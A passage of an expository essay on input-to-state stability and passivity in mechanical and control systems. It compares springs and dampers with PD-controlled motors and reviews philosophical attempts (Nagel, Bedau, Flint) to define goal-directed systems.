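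Their theory assumes that no chain of undisturbed motions leads from one part of the target back to the same part. Friction guarantees this for the ball, because its energy falls along every such motion. Without friction, a ball that rolled off the ridge would cross a valley and climb back to the ridge.

Under this assumption, Angeli and Efimov prove that several conditions are equivalent, and they call a system that satisfies them ISS with respect to the set. One condition is an asymptotic gain, which means that in the long run the distance to the nearest rest point is at most a function of the size of the disturbance. Another is a Lyapunov inequality of the usual form, which has to hold only up to an additive constant. For the damped ball, the force near the ridge points away from x = 0, which makes the loss term xU'(x) negative, but never less than −¼. The function W therefore satisfies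 the inequality up to a constant, and the ball is ISS with respect to its three rest points.

However, the familiar estimate with a fading β term fails. If a ball sits exactly on the ridge for a very long time and is then nudged very slightly, the β term has already faded and the γ term is tiny, but the ball still passes through points half a unit from the nearest rest point on its way down. The bound therefore applies to where the ball ends up but cannot apply at every moment on the way.

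A pendulum with friction is another passive system of this kind. It has two rest points, one hanging down and one standing upright, and Angeli and Efimov show that it is ISS with respect to the pair. A strong enough constant torque makes it spin forever, but this is consistent with the ISS estimate because the pendulum's angle is never more than half a turn from either rest point and friction limits its speed.

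*Characterizations of Integral Input-to-State Stability for systems with multiple invariant sets* (Forni and Angeli) extends iISS in the same way. *Advances in control and estimation of complex systems* (Barroso, 2020) gives a version in which a system is iISS if it dissipates some energy whenever an output is nonzero, the disturbance d adds at most σ(|d|), and a zero output forces the undisturbed state towards the target set. With velocity as the output, this covers a viscously damped ball in any infinitely high bowl with finitely many rest points.

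Small disturbances can destabilize passive systems, even strictly passive ones. Because of this, Barroso, Ushirobira and colleagues (2021), in *On robustness against disturbances of passive systems with multiple invariant sets*, give conditions under which such systems are input-to-state stable (ISS) or integral input-to-state stable (iISS), sometimes only with added output feedback. They apply these conditions to models of interacting species.

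### Friction at one end only

In all these examples, friction acts directly on the part that moves. A long flexible beam may lose energy only at its tip, so vibrations elsewhere have to travel there before anything damps them. *Input-to-state stability of second-order port-Hamiltonian systems* (Elghazi, Jacob and Prieur, 2026) studies such beams and similar bodies. The equations of a port-Hamiltonian system are built from its stored energy and the ports through which energy enters and leaves. In the systems studied, the body is passive and has a passive spring and damper at its boundary, where disturbances also act.

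They prove an ISS estimate under conditions similar to those for the ball. The spring's potential energy must grow at least quadratically, which excludes the ramp-like bowl. The damping force must stay roughly proportional to speed, which excludes the weak damper. A further condition ensures that the motion at the boundary reveals enough about the motion inside. The proof adds a term to the energy argument, much as W added a product of displacement and velocity. Their worked example is a beam clamped at one end, with a stiffening spring and a viscous damper at the other.

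Their estimate measures a disturbance by its accumulated square, so its bound grows with time if the push never stops. But an intermediate step in the proof gives a bound that doesn't grow. Over each interval of some fixed length T, the energy at the end is at most β₀ < 1 times the energy at the start, plus a constant C times the accumulated square of the disturbance in that interval. A disturbance that never exceeds D adds at most CTD² per interval, and summing the geometric series keeps its total contribution below CTD²/(1 − β₀). The beam is therefore ISS in the same sense as the ball.

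Elghazi and colleagues note that the spring and damper at the tip may be part of the structure, such as an attached oscillator, or a control device added to suppress vibration. The equations and the proof are the same in either case.

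## Can the equations of motion tell a regulator from a spring?

What holds for the beam also holds for a single mass. Suppose an engineer takes the mass off its spring, puts it on a smooth flat floor and connects it to a motor. Sensors measure the position x and the velocity v, and a controller makes the motor exert the force

u = −k(x − x*) − cv,

where x* is a number in the controller's memory. Engineers call this PD control, for proportional-derivative, because the first term is proportional to the error and the second to its rate of change. With a disturbance d, the law of motion is

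m x'' + c x' + k(x − x*) = d.

A mass with a damper of strength c, on a spring of stiffness k that is slack at x*, has exactly the same equation.

The equation fixes the motion for every starting state and every disturbance, so every result about the spring also holds for the motor-driven mass. With m = c = k = 1, it has the same gain as the spring, and the worst push of size D moves it the same distance from its target, 1.39 D. It is also passive at the disturbance port, so a hand pushing on the mass can never get more energy out of it than the starting value of ½mv² + ½k(x − x*)². No spring stores the energy in the second term, so the motor may have to take it from a battery.

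### Robot arms and artificial springs

David Angeli's *Input-to-state stability of PD-controlled robotic systems* (1999) uses robot arms to illustrate the theorem used in the alternative proof for the ball. The argument is the same, except that motors supply the restoring force and the damping.

The likeness survives even when the controller has to estimate the velocity. Nunes and colleagues assume an arm with position sensors only, and pass the position through a filter. For a single joint with angle q, the filter's output ν obeys

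μν' = q' − ν,

so ν follows the true velocity q' with a short lag μ. The motor then applies the damping torque −Kν. A damper of strength K in series with a spring of stiffness K/μ transmits a torque that obeys the same equation. The function with which Nunes and colleagues prove ISS contains the term ½μKν², and this is exactly the energy that the spring would store. There is no such spring in the arm, only a filter in the controller.

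PD control can fail in the same way as springs. Sontag describes an arm that rotates about a pivot while its hand slides in and out, with one PD controller for the angle and another for the distance r from the pivot. If the set points stay fixed, the arm settles. But some set points that move within a bounded range cause "nonlinear resonance", and the motion grows without limit, so the arm is iISS but not ISS. A moving set point enters the equations as a force, just as moving the far end of a spring does. If springs and dampers replaced both motors, moving their anchor points in the same pattern would cause the same resonance. The arm's geometry causes this weakness, because the centrifugal force on the hand is mrθ'², where θ' is the turning speed, and once θ'² is greater than k/m this force exceeds the spring force kr at every distance.

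### Designing a bowl

Borja and Ortega describe the controller in passivity-based control as a device that transforms and dissipates energy, and they divide its design into two steps. Energy shaping gives the system a new storage function with its minimum at the target. Damping injection then makes the system lose energy until it gets there. For a mechanical system with energy E, the engineer chooses a function Φ of the position x and applies the force −Φ'(x) − cv. The system then behaves as if its energy were E + Φ.

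A pendulum that has to stand upright shows how much this can change. Let θ be its angle from the vertical, counting full turns, in units that make its moment of inertia 1 and its potential energy cos θ. Its potential energy is highest when it is upright, so without a motor the slightest nudge makes it fall. If we choose Φ = θ², the motor exerts the torque −2θ − cθ'. The new potential energy is cos θ + θ² − 1, which has its only minimum at θ = 0. The restoring torque, 2θ − sin θ, always points towards that minimum and grows without bound. The proof for the ball therefore applies unchanged, and the upright pendulum is ISS. A torsion spring of stiffness 2 and a damper with coefficient c, both at the pivot, would exert the same torque as the motor.

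If the pendulum starts at rest at θ = 1, the position term −2θ does 1 unit of work by the time the pendulum settles upright. Raising the pendulum takes 1 − cos 1 = 0.46 of this, and the damping term removes the other 0.54, which equals the new potential energy at the start. *Optimal Energy Shaping via Neural Approximators* (2021) gives the general rule for a common version of the method, in which the shaped energy is the stored energy minus the energy the controller has supplied.

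Real motors have a maximum force, and Borja notes that one can choose Φ and the damping to stay within it. On a floor with friction, Φ = √(1 + x²) − 1 keeps the motor's force below 1 at any distance. This Φ is the ramp-like bowl from the previous section, so the motor-driven puck is strongly iISS but not ISS.

In a variant called control by interconnection, the controller has its own state. In the simplest case, the state's rate of change equals the output of the plant (the system the controller acts on), and the controller's force is the slope of a function S of the state. If the output is velocity and S is ½k times the square of the state, the controller's equations are those of a spring.

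Not every control law has a passive counterpart. Hogan, in *Interaction Stability*, considers a mass on a spring and damper whose motor uses integral action, so its force keeps building as long as an error lasts. This system can be stable by itself but become unstable when attached to a heavier object, whereas a plain spring and damper remain stable with any mass attached. Hogan's remedy is to make the robot behave like a passive physical system when something touches it. An equation can therefore show that a system is active at the port and so must contain an energy source, but a system whose equation is passive may still contain a regulator.

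### Every system that is ISS has an "energy"

Unlike a gas furnace, PD control resembles a spring by construction, but the 1995 theorem of Sontag and Wang covers both. By this theorem, every ISS system has a function W like the one for the ball. Even in a system that stores no energy, W serves the same role as stored energy.

The marble in honey shows where such a function comes from. Its undisturbed position is e^(−t) x(0), and the squared distance added up over the whole future is

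∫ x² dt = ½x(0)².

This is the W of the first section. It measures the error still to come, and it falls over time because it excludes past error. One can construct a similar function for any other system that reliably settles, though it may have to use a function of distance other than the square to keep the total finite.

Sontag sketches how the proof handles disturbances. An ISS system has a margin ρ such that the state still converges to the target if the disturbance never exceeds ρ(|x|). The margin grows with distance, so a system farther from its target can withstand a larger disturbance. An earlier kind of theorem then provides a single smooth function W that falls along every motion within the margin. When the disturbance exceeds the margin, |x| must be small compared with |d|, so a function of |d| alone limits how fast W can rise. The proof uses only the state's return to the target,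 so it holds whatever mechanism causes that return.

Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the heated room cools by 0.1 degrees an hour for each degree that it is warmer than outside. The heater warms it by 0.4 degrees an hour for each degree that it is below 25 °C. The room settles at 20 °C, where both rates are 2 degrees an hour. Someone opens a window until the room cools to 10 °C, then closes it. Let W = ½x², where x is the deviation from 20 °C. W is 50 when the window closes and falls towards zero as the room warms, while the room's heat content rises. W falls fastest at the start, when the heater is working three times as hard as it does at 20 °C. W has units of degrees squared, and the supply rate in its inequality isn't a flow of power, so we can't infer the heater's energy use from the fall in W.

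There is an even stronger result of this sort. After a suitable change of coordinates, according to a theorem that Sontag reports, every ISS system satisfies

∫ |x|² dt ≤ |x(0)|² + ∫ |d|² dt.

The theorem excludes systems with four- or five-dimensional states, because its proof relies on results in topology that did not cover those dimensions. All other ISS systems, whether springs or furnaces, satisfy the same inequality with the same constants.

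### Friction as an optimal controller

Perhaps a regulator, unlike a spring, minimizes something. In optimal control, an engineer chooses a cost function, such as error plus effort, and looks for the control law that minimizes its total over time. Inverse optimal control starts from the law and looks for a cost function that it minimizes. Rudolf Kalman studied this problem for linear systems in 1964, and Moylan and Anderson extended it to nonlinear systems in 1973. *An Inverse Optimality Method to Solve a Class of Optimal Control* (2010) recounts that work in the 1960s concentrated on linear systems and aerospace applications, and that interest in the nonlinear case revived about thirty years later. Sepulchre, Janković and Kokotović gave a standard account in 1997.

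Friction turns out to be optimal in this sense. Take a ball in a frictionless bowl as the plant, and let u be any force we might apply to it:

m x'' + U'(x) = u.

The bowl only exchanges kinetic and potential energy, so E' = uv. At each moment, charge ½cv² for speed and u²/(2c) for effort. A little algebra gives

½cv² + u²/(2c) = (u + cv)²/(2c) − uv.

The last term is −E'. Added up from the start until the ball has come to rest at the bottom, where E = 0, it contributes E(0), and so

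total cost = E(0) + ∫ (u + cv)²/(2c) dt.

The integral is never negative, and it is zero only if u = −cv throughout. The friction force therefore minimizes the objective among all forces that would bring the ball to rest at the bottom, and the minimum is the ball's initial mechanical energy.

We can check this by releasing the ball from rest at x = 1 with m = c = k = 1, so that E(0) = ½. With friction, u² = v², so the cost accumulates at the rate v². The energy falls at the same rate until none is left, so the total cost is ½. Other forces also bring the ball to rest at the bottom, but at a higher cost.

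| Force on the ball | Total cost |
|---|---|
| −v (friction with c = 1) | 0.500 |
| −½v (half the friction) | 0.625 |
| −2v (twice the friction) | 0.625 |
| −v − x (friction plus a second spring) | 0.875 |

Halving the friction lets the ball swing for longer, and doubling it increases the effort term in the cost. The second spring gives the highest cost because this cost function does not penalize displacement, so the effort of pulling the ball towards the bottom is wasted.

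The result extends to other passive systems. In *Passive feedback control for nonlinear systems*, Breiten and Karsai (2025) prove that if a passive plant has output y, the feedback u = −y minimizes a cost made up of the output, the plant's own losses and the control effort. The minimum cost is again the stored energy. They assume that the output and the losses are never both zero away from the target. The frictionless ball violates this assumption at the top of every swing, but the argument above doesn't need it, because friction still brings the ball to rest at the bottom.

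The cost for friction ignores displacement, which arguably makes it a strange thing for a regulator to minimize. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) calls a cost meaningful if it is zero when the states and controls are all zero and positive otherwise. The cost for friction fails this test, since a ball held still on the wall by a peg has zero cost. But this objection rules out only the friction example, as the example of a door closer will show.

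A more serious difficulty is that the cost is derived from the law. If the oil in a damper warms up and c falls, the damper immediately becomes optimal for a different cost, which penalizes speed less and effort more. The same happens with engineered regulators. The unicycle paper gives a family of control laws that steer a wheeled vehicle to a chosen position and heading, and whatever positive gains the engineer picks, the law minimizes a cost whose formula contains those gains. Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, asks why anyone would want a law to be optimal in this sense, given how little control the designer has over what it optimizes. He answers that optimal laws have useful side effects, above all robustness.

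A system can have this kind of robustness without being ISS. The calculation for friction works in any bowl where the damped ball settles at the bottom, including the bowl ½ln(1+x²), where the ball is only iISS.

### Where does the controller begin?

*Inverse Optimal Control and Passivity-Based Design for Converter-Based Microgrids* (2023) points out that some stabilizing laws are not optimal for any cost function of the usual form. Grüne states the exact condition for cost functions that consist of a non-negative state term plus the square of the control. The law u = −y is stabilizing and optimal for some such function if and only if the plant with output y is zero-state detectable and dissipative with supply rate uy + ½y². The plant need not be passive, because the ½y² term lets it generate a limited amount of energy.

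A door closer, the spring and damper that pull a door shut, is a good test of whether this condition separates regulators from springs. In the slides *Control as Interconnection*, Willems treats the door as the plant and the closer as the controller, as an example that doesn't fit the usual picture of control, in which sensors send measurements to a processor that sends commands to actuators. He had already argued in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback* (1997) that the feedback loop with inputs and outputs is less universal than engineers are taught, and that we should think of control as connecting one system to another.

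Let the door have unit inertia and swing freely, so that x'' = u, and let the closer supply u = −kx − cv. Completing the square as before gives, for any u that shuts the door from rest at x(0),

∫ [k²x² + (c² − 2k)v² + u²] dt = kc x(0)² + ∫ (u + kx + cv)² dt.

The closer therefore minimizes the integral on the left. With k = 1 and c = 2, the door shuts as fast as possible without swinging past the frame, and the cost is x² + 2v² + u². This cost is positive whenever the door is open or moving, so it is meaningful by the unicycle paper's standard. The closer is an optimal controller even though it has no sensor or motor.

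With k = 1 and c = 1, the formula becomes x² − v² + u². The −v² term lowers the cost as speed increases, so the state cost can be negative. Kalman's condition shows that no other cost function of the usual form would make the closer optimal either. The closer is optimal only if c² is at least 2k, which corresponds to a damping ratio of about 0.71 or more.

But k = c = 1 is also the example in which friction was optimal. There the plant was a mass on a spring and the controller was the damper alone. Here the plant is a free mass and the controller is the spring and damper together. The motion is the same in both cases, and whether the controller counts as optimal depends on which parts we assign to it. The equation

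x'' + x' + x = 0

contains no such division. A motor that imitates the spring and damper doesn't change this, because the calculation uses the force and not the device that produces it.

### What the closed-loop equation leaves out

If the spring and damper were sealed in one box and the motor, sensors and battery in another, with only a rod sticking out of each to hold the mass, nobody could tell the boxes apart by pushing on the mass and recording how it moves. This holds as long as the motor follows its programmed law. The closed-loop equation describes the force on the mass and omits everything else in the box, such as the battery's charge, the sensor's signal and the stored number x*.

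Simple tests can reveal some of what the equations omit. If we disconnect the battery, the mass on the motor no longer returns to x*, but the mass on the spring still does. Covering the position sensor has a similar effect, because the motor's force can no longer depend on where the mass is. We can give the motor-driven mass a new target by overwriting x*, without changing the motor or the mass, but to change where the mass on the spring settles, we have to move the spring's anchor. We could also open both boxes and check whether the part that produces the restoring force is separate from the part that the disturbance moves.

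These tests check different things, namely a source of energy, the use of information, the response to changed circumstances and the internal structure, so their results can differ. A mechanical governor on a steam engine senses speed without electronics, and one can retarget a door closer with a screwdriver. The room with a heater still settles after the power is disconnected, but at a different steady temperature.

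## What did philosophers add to rule out the marble in the bowl?

Long before control theorists defined ISS, philosophers tried to say in purely physical terms what it is for a system to have a goal. They wanted a definition that included a woodpecker hunting for grubs but excluded a pendulum coming to rest. The behaviour they chose as the mark of a goal was close to ISS, so the marble in the bowl also met the definition, and much of the later debate is about what to add to rule it out.

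### Persistence and plasticity

The project grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener and two colleagues began the project in 1943 with an analysis in which they also asked where a system's energy comes from. Gerd Sommerhoff continued it in *Analytical Biology* (1950), Richard Braithwaite in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), and Ernest Nagel in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and *Teleology Revisited* (1977). If the project succeeded, biologists could talk about goals without attributing minds to kidneys or supposing that future events cause present ones.

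Nagel named two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal along different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. In ISS terms, plasticity corresponds roughly to convergence from many starting states, and persistence to a bound on the effect of disturbances.

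The water in a mammal's blood was Nagel's main example. In his simplified account, the blood stays at about 90% water because the kidneys take water out and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks, the kidneys work faster and the muscles release less, and when it sweats, the reverse happens. Let w be the deviation from 90%, and suppose that each organ responds in proportion to w. Then

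w' = −(k₁ + k₂)w + d,

where k₁ and k₂ are the strengths of the two responses and d is the drinking or sweating. Apart from the rate constant, this is the equation of the marble in honey.

Many systems that tend towards an equilibrium are persistent and plastic, including marbles in bowls and pendulums swinging in gusts of wind, but hardly anyone thinks that they have goals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Solving it requires a condition that excludes these systems but keeps the kidneys, the woodpecker and the steam engine with a governor.

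Bedau also counts the frictionless pendulum, whose equilibrium is steady swinging, as an example of the equilibrium problem, but it is a weaker one because the problem needs friction. A push permanently changes the size of the swings, so the pendulum doesn't persist in any particular swing. If swings of every size count as the same equilibrium, the target is about as large as the basin, which is why the capped bottle was excluded.

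One quick solution is to count a persistent and plastic system as having a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau gives three reasons against this. It implies that nothing had goals before humans existed. It also implies that undiscovered organisms have no goals, because nobody takes an interest in them. And a marble does not gain a goal when someone cares whether it returns to the bottom of a bowl.

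### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, added the condition that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent. This means that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The condition is meant to rule out marbles and pendulums, which are thought too simple to have goals. But Nagel did not make clear which variables it covers, so Bedau works through six versions, some from Nagel's later replies to critics and one from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick.

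| Version of the condition | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| S1. At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, and one hanging from a balloon, pass |
| S2. At least two independent restoring forces govern it | A pendulum with a magnet beneath it passes |
| S3. The independent restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail |
| S4. The deflecting forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most systems that do have goals fail |
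| S5. As S4, except for the balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl passes, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance |
| S6. The causal link from deflection to restoration is not simple and direct | A needlessly complicated pendulum passes |

The rubber pendulum gets longer and shorter as the temperature changes. The balloon pendulum rises and sinks with the air pressure, and the change in height slightly alters the pull of gravity. Each has a second independent variable, but neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. These counterexamples succeed because the added variable does nothing to bring the bob back. Varying the length can even make small swings grow instead of dying out. With a damping ratio of 0.05, this happens if the length varies by more than about 7% either way and goes through two cycles of variation in each full swing.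 Temperature usually changes too slowly to cause this in Bedau's pendulum.

S1 also gives the wrong results when applied to state variables. Bedau grants that it excludes the plain marble, but a marble at any position can have any velocity, so position and velocity are independent by Nagel's own definition, and the marble satisfies S1. The simplest model of a heated room has only one state variable, temperature, so S1 excludes the room.

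Perhaps the independent variables must be the ones that do the restoring. The blood has two of these, the kidneys and the muscles, but a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet also has two, gravity and magnetism. The pendulum's angle fixes both forces, just as the blood's water content fixes both the kidneys' response and the muscles'. A defender of Nagel therefore can't rule out the pendulum for lacking independent variables without also ruling out the blood, so Bedau's example works. S2 is also too strict, because it excludes the motor-driven mass of the previous section, which has only one restoring force.

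Gravity and magnetism do not work together in any special way, which suggests asking for coordination. Bedau replies that the kidneys and muscles don't either, since each responds only to the water in the blood. This is true of Nagel's simplified account, but less clearly true of real mammals, in which the brain monitors the concentration of the blood and controls both thirst and the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. So the exclusion of the kidneys is not the best argument against S3. Bedau also holds that some complex equilibrium systems pass it, and a car's suspension illustrates how. An anti-roll bar is a steel rod that links the left and right wheels and twists when one rises further than the other. With x₁ and x₂ as the two displacements, the force on the left wheel is

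−kx₁ − r(x₁ − x₂),

where k is the stiffness of its own spring and r that of the bar. Each wheel's restoring force thus depends on what the other wheel is doing, and the whole arrangement consists of springs.

### Balanced forces

The next two versions concern the relation between the disturbance and the response. Nagel had argued that a pendulum's restoring force is not independent of the force that deflects it. Bedau agrees that the two forces balance, but points out that they also balance in a working regulator, because a persistent system is one in which restoring forces eventually match deflecting ones. S4 would therefore exclude nearly everything that has a goal.

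Bedau's conclusion is right, but he overstates the balance when he describes the forces in an equilibrium system as equal and opposite at each moment. If they were, a marble at rest would never move. In the earlier example of the unit spring and damper, under a steady push of 1, the restoring force starts at 0, rises to 1.16 as the mass overshoots, and later settles at 1. At any moment the push can have any strength, whatever the position of the mass, so the two forces are independent by Nagel's definition. In the long run they are not independent, because a steady push determines where the mass settles. The same is true of the mass on the motor. So whether we judge independence at a single moment or over the long run, S4 puts the spring and the regulator in the same class.

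Nagel accepted a related criticism from Andrew Woodfield and changed the condition. The forces may balance, as long as the balance results from the system's own structure and not from a law of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor, in which weights on hinged arms swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the steam supply. The engine's speed and the spread of the arms depend on each other only because the parts are connected, so if someone disconnects the governor, any speed is compatible with any spread.

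Bedau answers that the marble depends on structure too. If the bowl shatters or loses its sides, nothing balances a push on the marble any longer. Nagel could reply that the two cases differ, because a disconnected governor's arms can still spread to any angle, but a shattered bowl leaves no restoring variable that could vary by itself.

A spring makes Bedau's point without this weakness. Its length is independent of the mass's position until someone hooks the two together, after which the position fixes the length. Nagel says the same of the governor, so S5 admits a door closer. It may exclude a rock falling to the ground, since the law of gravity relates the rock's position to the force on it without any special arrangement of parts.

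### Complicated causes

Van Gulick suggested that in a system with a goal, the link between deflection and restoration is never simple and direct. This rules out the marble in the bowl, where the link is simple and direct, but not a guided missile. To show that complexity isn't enough to give a system a goal, Bedau imagines an absurd pendulum. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and all of this hangs from the bob of another pendulum, inside a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature, which changes the length of the rubber band.

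The pendulum example is inconclusive. The traffic affects the pendulum, but it isn't on the path from a push on the bob to the force that returns it, and that path is still fairly short. Another example avoids this objection. Suppose the mass pushes a piston, which drives oil through a long pipe to a second piston, which turns a set of levers that compress a spring in another building. The link is long and indirect, but the system is still a damped spring. Conversely, some thermostats regulate temperature with little more than a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks the heater's circuit. The length of the causal chain therefore doesn't separate regulators from springs.

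Bedau concludes that no condition of this type will work, because a system cannot acquire a goal merely by having more variables or more roundabout causes. The failure of six versions doesn't establish this, and Bedau refers to another essay for a general argument. The equations in the previous section support the claim only for conditions on how a system moves, since a spring and a motor can move in exactly the same way. Some philosophers defined goal-directedness by internal features such as negative feedback, in which a system's output acts back on the system to reduce its error. Bedau says in a note that analogous conclusions apply to these definitions, but his six versions mostly concern forces and their independence, and none mentions a sensor or a source of energy.

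### Behaviour that is good for something

Bedau himself rules out marbles and pendulums by appealing to value. On his account, an equilibrium system is not goal-directed when its tendency to keep its equilibrium is of no value to anything. Finding grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble may roll around in a bowl without benefiting anyone.

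To test this, Bedau adds value to the marble without changing anything else about it. In one example, a creature's organ of balance consists of something like a marble in a bowl, and the creature stays upright as long as the marble-like object stays at the bottom. In another, people put a marble and bowl on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases, Bedau says, the marble and bowl have a function and are part of a goal-directed system, although they move exactly as before.

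Bedau argues that value makes the difference, not the larger system alone. The creature and the people matter because they benefit. A solar system full of planets, rings and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system, but neither would have a goal.

Here, X is "good for" Y only if Y has interests that don't depend on what anyone else thinks of Y, and X promotes or partly constitutes those interests. Water is good for a plant, which can flourish or wither. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs a continual supply of water, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests. Bedau leaves it to a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and whirlpools do not.

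Tying goals to benefit has the advantage of making sense of faults. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C develops a fault and holds the room at 30 °C. It still recovers from open windows just as reliably, so by the criteria of persistence and plasticity, its goal is now 30 °C. Bedau therefore objects to counting every equilibrium system as goal-directed, since a defective system would simply have a different goal. If goals depend on benefit, we can say that the thermostat is for keeping the room at 20 °C and is failing.

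The criterion still concerns something outside the system's dynamics. The marble in the creature's balance organ has the same equation of motion as a marble that is of no use to anyone, so it responds the same way to every push. Taking the organ apart would not reveal the difference, which lies in the marble's relation to the creature. Bedau accepts this and concludes that a system's own causal dynamics do not determine whether it has a goal.

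Value cannot separate a spring from a regulator when both provide the same benefit. A door closer with a spring and one with a motor, for example, benefit the same people in the same way. Value also fails to exclude some systems that merely return to equilibrium. When rain raises the level of a pond, the extra water runs out over the lowest point of the bank and the level returns to where it was. This benefits the fish, but few people would say that the pond aims at a certain depth. Bedau proposes value only as a necessary condition, so the pond is not a counterexample, but something else must exclude it.

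There are also regulators that benefit nobody, such as a thermostat that still heats an abandoned house. Bedau allows for cases like this by adding that it may be enough if someone believed or intended the behaviour to be valuable, as the person who installed the thermostat did. But suppose that parts in a scrapyard fell together by chance and formed a working thermostat and heater, which kept an empty shed at 20 °C. The device would have no goal by Bedau's criterion, even though it would still be a regulator.

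Another difficulty concerns what value is. Bedau says his theory is compatible with many views, including the projectivist view that observers project value onto a world that contains none. But on that view, a system has a goal only because of someone's attitudes, which is close to the account based on human interest that Bedau had rejected. To keep his objections to that account, he needs interests that exist whether or not anyone recognizes them. He does argue that a plant's health is a less controversial matter of fact than justice or fairness. Explaining a plant's good by its natural function may be circular, because Bedau explains functions by what is good. He thinks such a circle could still be informative, since many families of concepts define one another.

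### Why not let the marble count?

Flint instead lets the marble count as an optimizing system. A commenter, using an example credited to Ramana Kumar, asked whether adding a large black hole to a galaxy would turn the galaxy into an optimizing system. Flint answered that it would. So would a large planet that draws smaller ones into itself. Flint compared the black hole to a ball rolling down a hill, said that it does not seem alive or agentic, and conceded that the definition was therefore not yet a good definition of agency. In this scheme, agents are a special case of the broader category of optimizing systems.

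In reply, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way to distinguish the special case. A task consists of an environment and a target. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that target. The object's generality depends on how many tasks it can solve, how different they are, and how quickly and robustly it solves them. A bowl solves the task of bringing a marble to one spot on a table, while a robot that can carry marbles, close windows and build chairs solves many more tasks.

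Flint accepted this but noted that someone has to tell the robot where to take the marble, and a robot with different coordinates in its memory is, strictly speaking, a different object. Flint therefore considered a function that takes a goal and returns an object suited to it. Shah's grading gives a reason to treat the marble as a limiting case, but it doesn't determine what counts as one object. A table on which someone can slide the bowl to any spot also provides a suitable object for each target.

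In biology, Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea defend a similarly broad view. Their field theory explains goal-directedness in terms of larger structures outside a thing that direct it. For instance, the way food is spread through water directs a bacterium as it swims towards the food. *Resolving teleology’s false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) applies this account across biology and also to "purely physical goal-directed systems", so a marble is not disqualified by being inanimate.

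They contrast their view with that of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who distinguished two kinds of process. Teleomatic processes reach an end simply by following natural laws, as when a rock falls until something stops it or hot iron cools. Teleonomic processes, such as the development of an embryo, reach their end under the control of a built-in program. By this distinction, the marble is presumably teleomatic and the motor-driven mass teleonomic, since the mass has a target number in its controller. But the distinction depends on what is inside the system, so an observer who sees only how the mass moves cannot apply it.

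Babcock and McShea think that talk of goals requires the possibility of failure. Squirrels eat most acorns, and a lion that always caught the gazelle would not need to try. They argue that this possibility is compatible with determinism, because freedom is always with respect to something in particular. The atoms in a drifting helium balloon may follow physical laws exactly, but with respect to the balloon, each is free to be anywhere inside it.

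This condition doesn't obviously exclude the marble, because the marble fails whenever a push sends it over the rim. An outside field also doesn't distinguish the spring from the motor. If the field that directs the mass is the pattern of forces on it, the field is the same in both cases.

### Does the term then fit nearly everything?

Nagel wrote that if every process that restores an equilibrium, such as the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl, were goal-directed, the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous".

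A commenter on Flint's essay pressed much the same point with a metal bar. Heat spreads through the bar until its temperature is uniform, from almost any initial distribution that doesn't vaporize it. This resembles the marble even in its mathematics. Divide the bar into two halves that exchange heat at a rate h, and let u be the difference between their temperatures. Then

u' = −2hu + d,

where d is the effect of heating one half from outside. With 2h = 1, this is the equation of the marble in honey. If the halves start at 80 °C and 20 °C, both end at 50 °C. If someone then warms one half to 60 °C, both end at 55 °C. The bar recovers its uniformity but not its former temperature.

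The commenter added that even the bottle cap, a standard example of something that does not optimize, returns to its shape after someone squeezes it. Any isolated system also drifts towards higher entropy, so it might count as an optimizing system with higher entropy as its target.

Whether an object counts as an optimizing system can also depend on the choice of target. Flint had excluded satellites, because a nudged satellite doesn't return to its orbit. Another commenter passed on a colleague's reply that air resistance slowly brings a low satellite down, so it is an optimizing system with respect to the target "a scorched pile of junk on the surface of the Earth". Rockets that hold the satellite in its orbit would then be a disturbance, but if the orbit is the target, they are part of the optimizing system and air resistance is the disturbance.

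The concept is still useful. When the target is definite, Flint's definition excludes some systems, such as the puck on a flat floor and a ball on a busy billiard table, neither of which returns to its starting point. A concept that applies to almost everything can also be useful if it comes in degrees, as temperature does. Flint proposed measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target relative to the basin. A rock that stays wherever anyone puts it would score zero because its target and basin are the same.

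These sizes depend on how one describes the system. A program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero has one target value. If the variable has 8 bits, the basin contains 256 values, and if it has 64 bits, about 18 billion billion. The 64-bit version therefore seems to be a far more powerful optimizer, although its task is no harder.

The marble has the same problem at the level of atoms. Flint's definition applies to closed systems, where entropy does not fall. A 5-gram marble that rolls down from a height of 5 centimetres turns about 2.5 millijoules into heat. At room temperature, this heat multiplies the number of arrangements of the atoms in the marble and bowl by about e^(6 × 10¹⁷). The target is small only if we count the marble's position and velocity and ignore the atoms. That is a sensible way to describe a marble, but we chose it, and a different description would give a different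 score.

Several commenters proposed replacing the target set with a utility function, which assigns a number to every state, and looking for systems that robustly increase it. This would cover someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and so has no final state to reach. Flint worried that we could then find, for any system, some function that it increases. The worry is justified for ISS systems, because a marble and a furnace both increase −W.

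A further objection is that optimization may not require returning to a target after disturbances. One commenter gave the example of a program that finds the lowest point of a function by working out the derivative symbolically and solving for where it is zero. The program computes the answer in one pass, with no sequence of guesses that could recover from a disturbance, yet the commenter considered it optimization.

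### Learning

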